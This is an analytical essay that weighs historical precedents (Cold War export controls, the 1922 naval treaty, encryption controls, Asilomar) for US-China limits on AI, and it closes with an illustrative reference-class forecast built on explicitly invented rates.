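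The Soviet economy made poor use of the Western technology it obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Managers at one chemical plant made their British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Central planners rewarded managers for meeting quotas, so a manager who stopped production to install something new took a risk for little gain.

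These failures make CoCom look more effective than it was. If the Soviet Union would have lagged anyway, the gap between East and West overstates what an embargo could do to China, whose companies have been good at adopting and improving foreign technology. China also has more ways to retaliate than the Soviet Union did. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Even the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*, which considers the Cold War controls successful, says the isolation of the communist economies helped those controls considerably.

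The controls also tended to spread. Officials tried to restrict only military technology, but civilian industry supports an army too. A 1976 Pentagon advisory report argued that even the commercial use of computers would better prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pressed its partners to restrict personal computers. In response to martial law in Poland, it extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions.

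CoCom, the Cold War system of Western export controls on communist countries, resembles the chip controls more closely than any nuclear case. In both, private companies made the goods, civilians used them, and the target was a nuclear-armed great power. If the chip controls follow the same pattern, they will slow China by an uncertain amount, leak, grow in scope, and strain alliances. CoCom is a much weaker guide to whether rivals will reach agreements. The superpowers signed SALT I and the INF Treaty while it was in force, so an embargo doesn't rule out arms control. But other pressures and inducements were present each time, which makes the embargo's own effect hard to isolate.

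Some State Department officials wanted to ease the controls to encourage the Soviets to accept arms limits. This use of export controls is the closest to the outcome that matters here, but it had two drawbacks. CoCom's other members didn't want Washington to turn a security embargo into a diplomatic tool. A concession could also improve the rival's weapons. During détente, the Nixon administration allowed an American company to sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of their missiles. Washington could face the same trade-off if it offered China better chips in exchange for a cap on training, because China could also use the chips for military AI.

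### The 1922 naval treaty

After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued the huge shipbuilding programs they had begun during the war, and Britain had to try to match them. The United States invited the other naval powers to a conference, which opened in Washington in November 1921. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates by proposing that they build no capital ships (in practice, battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap many of those they had. The American, British and Japanese fleets would then be in a ratio of 10:10:6.

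Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives the tonnage that Hughes wanted each country to give up:

| Country | Tons to give up | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 846,000 | 45% |
| Britain | 583,000 | 31% |
| Japan | 449,000 | 24% |

The United States, which made the demand, offered to give up the most, including 15 ships it was already building. Under the slightly milder final terms, it gave up 771,000 tons. The delegates signed the treaty on February 6, 1922.

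Britain accepted equality with the United States although it had the largest fleet. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) explains that the British feared they might end up third if the race continued. They also cared more about cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. France and Italy joined partly because Britain didn't want to be the only European power under limits.

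Japan found the terms hardest to accept. Its navy believed that it needed 70% of the American fleet's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy made much the same calculation, which is why Hughes insisted on 60%. American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, overruled his officers because a naval race would be expensive and he valued good relations with Washington. He also recognized that a treaty would shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes.

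In return, Katō obtained Article XIX, in which the three powers agreed not to strengthen their fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Without stronger bases in places such as Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan. Japan accepted the lower ratio partly because the United States had made itself less able to attack. This precedent supports combining limits with less coercive power rather than more. An equivalent for AI would be a promise not to prepare sabotage against the other side's data centers.

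As in the INF case, the pressure the United States exerted came from the prospect of losing a race. The American program was large enough to worry Britain and Japan, though the public wanted disarmament and Congress might not have paid for all the ships. The threat and the offer concerned the same ships, so accepting the limit removed the threat. A threat of sabotage is different because the means of sabotage remain after the rival has complied.

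Competition soon moved to the ships the Washington treaty had left out. The powers built cruisers, failed to agree on limits for them in 1927, and set some in London in 1930. By then opponents of the treaties were gaining strength in the Japanese navy. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the Washington limits expired at the end of 1936. A cap on the largest AI training runs could similarly shift competition to smaller runs, better algorithms or more computation when a model is in use.

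19FortyFive points out that battleships were easy to define and hard to hide. Large data centers are also hard to hide, but they are harder to define, since one building can train a frontier model or run ordinary cloud services. The powers that limited battleships failed to limit aircraft, which had many more civilian uses. The naval treaty is therefore a reasonable precedent for limits on a few very large projects, but a poor one for AI in general. It suggests that near equals can agree when a race is expensive, the items are countable and each side gives up something substantial. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) draws lessons from the treaty about nuclear competition among three powers, and a two-country cap on AI could also fail if a third country kept building.

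### Weapons that are hard to inspect

Anti-satellite and cyber weapons resemble the parts of AI rivalry that a cap on big training runs would miss, such as military software and models small enough to copy. Rivals failed to agree on limits for these weapons mainly because checking compliance would have revealed too much. If AI follows the same pattern, pressure won't accomplish much unless it also makes inspection safer. But these weapons provide only weak evidence about the effects of pressure, since nobody has compared the talks over them with similar talks held under threat.

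States may sign a ban they can't verify, and one of them may then cheat, as happened with biological weapons. This case is relevant to a possible ban on a particular AI capability, such as help with designing pathogens. Genetic engineering is a case of restraint without coercion. In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms stopped some of their experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming.

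Vermeer (2024) writes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, that everyone in the field observed that pause. But the field was small, and the questions were mostly technical. A 2023 call to pause AI development had no such success, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four main features: whether the technology posed security or safety risks, whether it was dual-use (military and civilian), whether it was hard for newcomers to develop, and whether it involved physical materials or equipment that governments could control. Nuclear technology had all four. Encryption was risky and dual-use, but newcomers could develop it cheaply and there was nothing physical to control. The early internet had equipment that governments could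 regulate but few obvious dangers. Genetic engineering in the 1970s had risks and physical materials, but it was easier for newcomers to develop, and Vermeer doesn't count it as dual-use.

Encryption is the most useful of these cases for anyone who hopes to control trained models. For about two decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined foreign users got it anyway, and American companies lost sales. The government removed most of the controls within a few years of a critical 1996 report from the National Academies. Some products kept the deliberately weak "export-grade" option, which contributed to flaws that researchers found as late as 2023 in a radio standard for emergency services. If AI follows the same pattern, pressure on a rival to stop sharing software will fail once copies are in circulation.

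Vermeer concludes that nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering are each incomplete models for AI. Nuclear-style institutions might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. Internet-style governance might suit AI that poses little risk. If AI turns out to be dangerous and cheap, Vermeer recommends drawing on how genetic engineering was governed and avoiding the mistakes made with encryption.

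This is a good way to organize the comparison, but one AI system can fit more than one description, because it may be expensive to train but cheap to copy. The four cases also mostly concern what governments could regulate, not what they could force a rival to accept. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. That is reasonable for testing popular analogies, but it doesn't produce a representative sample.

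### Technologies that spread through the economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most developed case for comparing AI to electricity. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains more from it than the country that invents it first. Such a technology improves over a long period and has uses in most industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook its rivals by applying machine tools and standardized production across many industries. A century later, Japan led in some kinds of electronics, but American businesses made more use of computers. In both cases, the advantage took decades to appear and depended on a broad supply of ordinary engineers.

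The Soviet Union's experience under CoCom fits this argument, and Lind and Mastanduno cite Ding to explain it. If AI follows the same pattern, wrecking a rival's best laboratory would do little to change the long-term balance of power. The two governments would have less reason to risk war over a training run, and they would have years to negotiate. They would also have less interest in capping frontier training, because a cap wouldn't determine who benefits most from AI.

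Ding's theory is about economic leadership, so it has little bearing on a model that could disable an enemy's defenses soon after training. It is also based on a handful of industrial revolutions, in which human engineers had to learn each new technology before they could apply it. AI that can do this work itself might spread much faster. The class of general-purpose technologies also has a selection problem, because people apply the label after a technology has spread, so a promising invention that found only a few uses isn't counted alongside electricity.

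### A forecast from three classes

A forecaster who can't choose one class could give each some weight. Suppose the question is whether China and the United States will sign a verifiable limit on AI within ten years, with and without American threats of sabotage. All the rates here are invented:

- In bargains over nuclear programs, 40% of disputes end in a limit with threats and 20% without.
- In talks between great powers over large, visible weapons, the rate is 30% either way.
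- For widely used technologies that are hard to inspect, it is 5% with threats and 15% without.

The forecast is a weighted average, as in the earlier reweighting of past cases, but each weight is now the probability that AI will behave like that class. The table shows the forecast for three sets of weights, in the order of the list.

| Weights | Limit with threats | Limit without threats | Effect of threats |
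|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 33.5% | 22.5% | +11 points |
| One third each | 25% | 21.7% | +3.3 points |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 16% | 20% | −4 points |

Threats help only if the third class has less than twice the weight of the first. A forecaster who considers all three sets of weights reasonable should report an effect between −4 and +11 points, along with that threshold, so that readers can see which side of it their own weights fall on.

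The rates are uncertain too. If the effect could be anywhere from 0 to +30 points in the nuclear class and from −20 to +5 in the third class, the range across the same three sets of weights becomes −12 to +18.5 points. It seems wise for the forecaster to also leave some weight for the possibility that AI behaves like none of these classes, which would widen the range further. With 20% on that possibility and the rest divided equally among the classes, the chance of a limit under threat could be anywhere from 20% to 40%.

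### Are the weights just opinions?

The weights in this calculation depend on judgment, and someone who wants threats to look useful could put 60% on the nuclear class and present the result as arithmetic. Using a single class has the same problem to a greater degree, because it gives that class a weight of 100% and every other class zero. Publishing the weights at least lets readers change them and see how the result changes. Forecasters can also have one group set the weights before another group estimates the rates, so that nobody adjusts the weights to get a preferred answer.

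But they can't easily check whether the weights were right. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. A weather service can learn which classes predict rain because it makes many forecasts, but there is only one rivalry between the United States and China over AI, and its outcome won't show whether 60% was a better weight than 40%.

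A more serious problem is that averaging can badly mislead when a case has features of several classes at once and those features affect each other, as they do in AI. Averaging the two statistics for Venn's patient would give him a 50% chance of getting better in Madeira. But English people with tuberculosis might nearly all recover there, or nearly all die, and either outcome would be consistent with both statistics. Averaging still makes sense when we don't know which class a case will behave like.

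### Different classes for different questions

A better approach is to divide the forecast into steps and use the class of past cases that fits each one. Before the rival signs a verifiable limit, it has to enter serious talks, the two sides have to find a limit they can check safely, and both have to accept its terms. Cases of compellence and sanctions are the best evidence on the first step. The anti-satellite talks, the naval treaty and the effects of past strikes on inspection are relevant to the second. For the third, the naval and INF treaties are more useful than agreements that only the weaker side had to keep. CoCom and the industrial revolutions Ding studied help estimate how a rival's progress will change its interests during the talks.

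With more invented numbers, suppose that without threats the chance of serious talks is 50%, the chance of then finding a safe way to check a limit is 40%, and the chance that both sides then accept the terms is 50%. The chance of an agreement is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%.

Now suppose that a threat of sabotage raises the chance of talks to 80%. If the rival responds by hiding its data centers and distrusting inspectors, and the chance of finding a safe way to check a limit falls to 20%, the result is

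0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8%.

The threat makes talks much more likely and an agreement slightly less likely. The threat would have helped if the chance of agreement had stayed above 25%. A forecaster who relied only on the record of compellence would have counted the talks as a success and missed the damage to inspection, while one who relied only on the anti-satellite talks would have missed that the threat made talks more likely.
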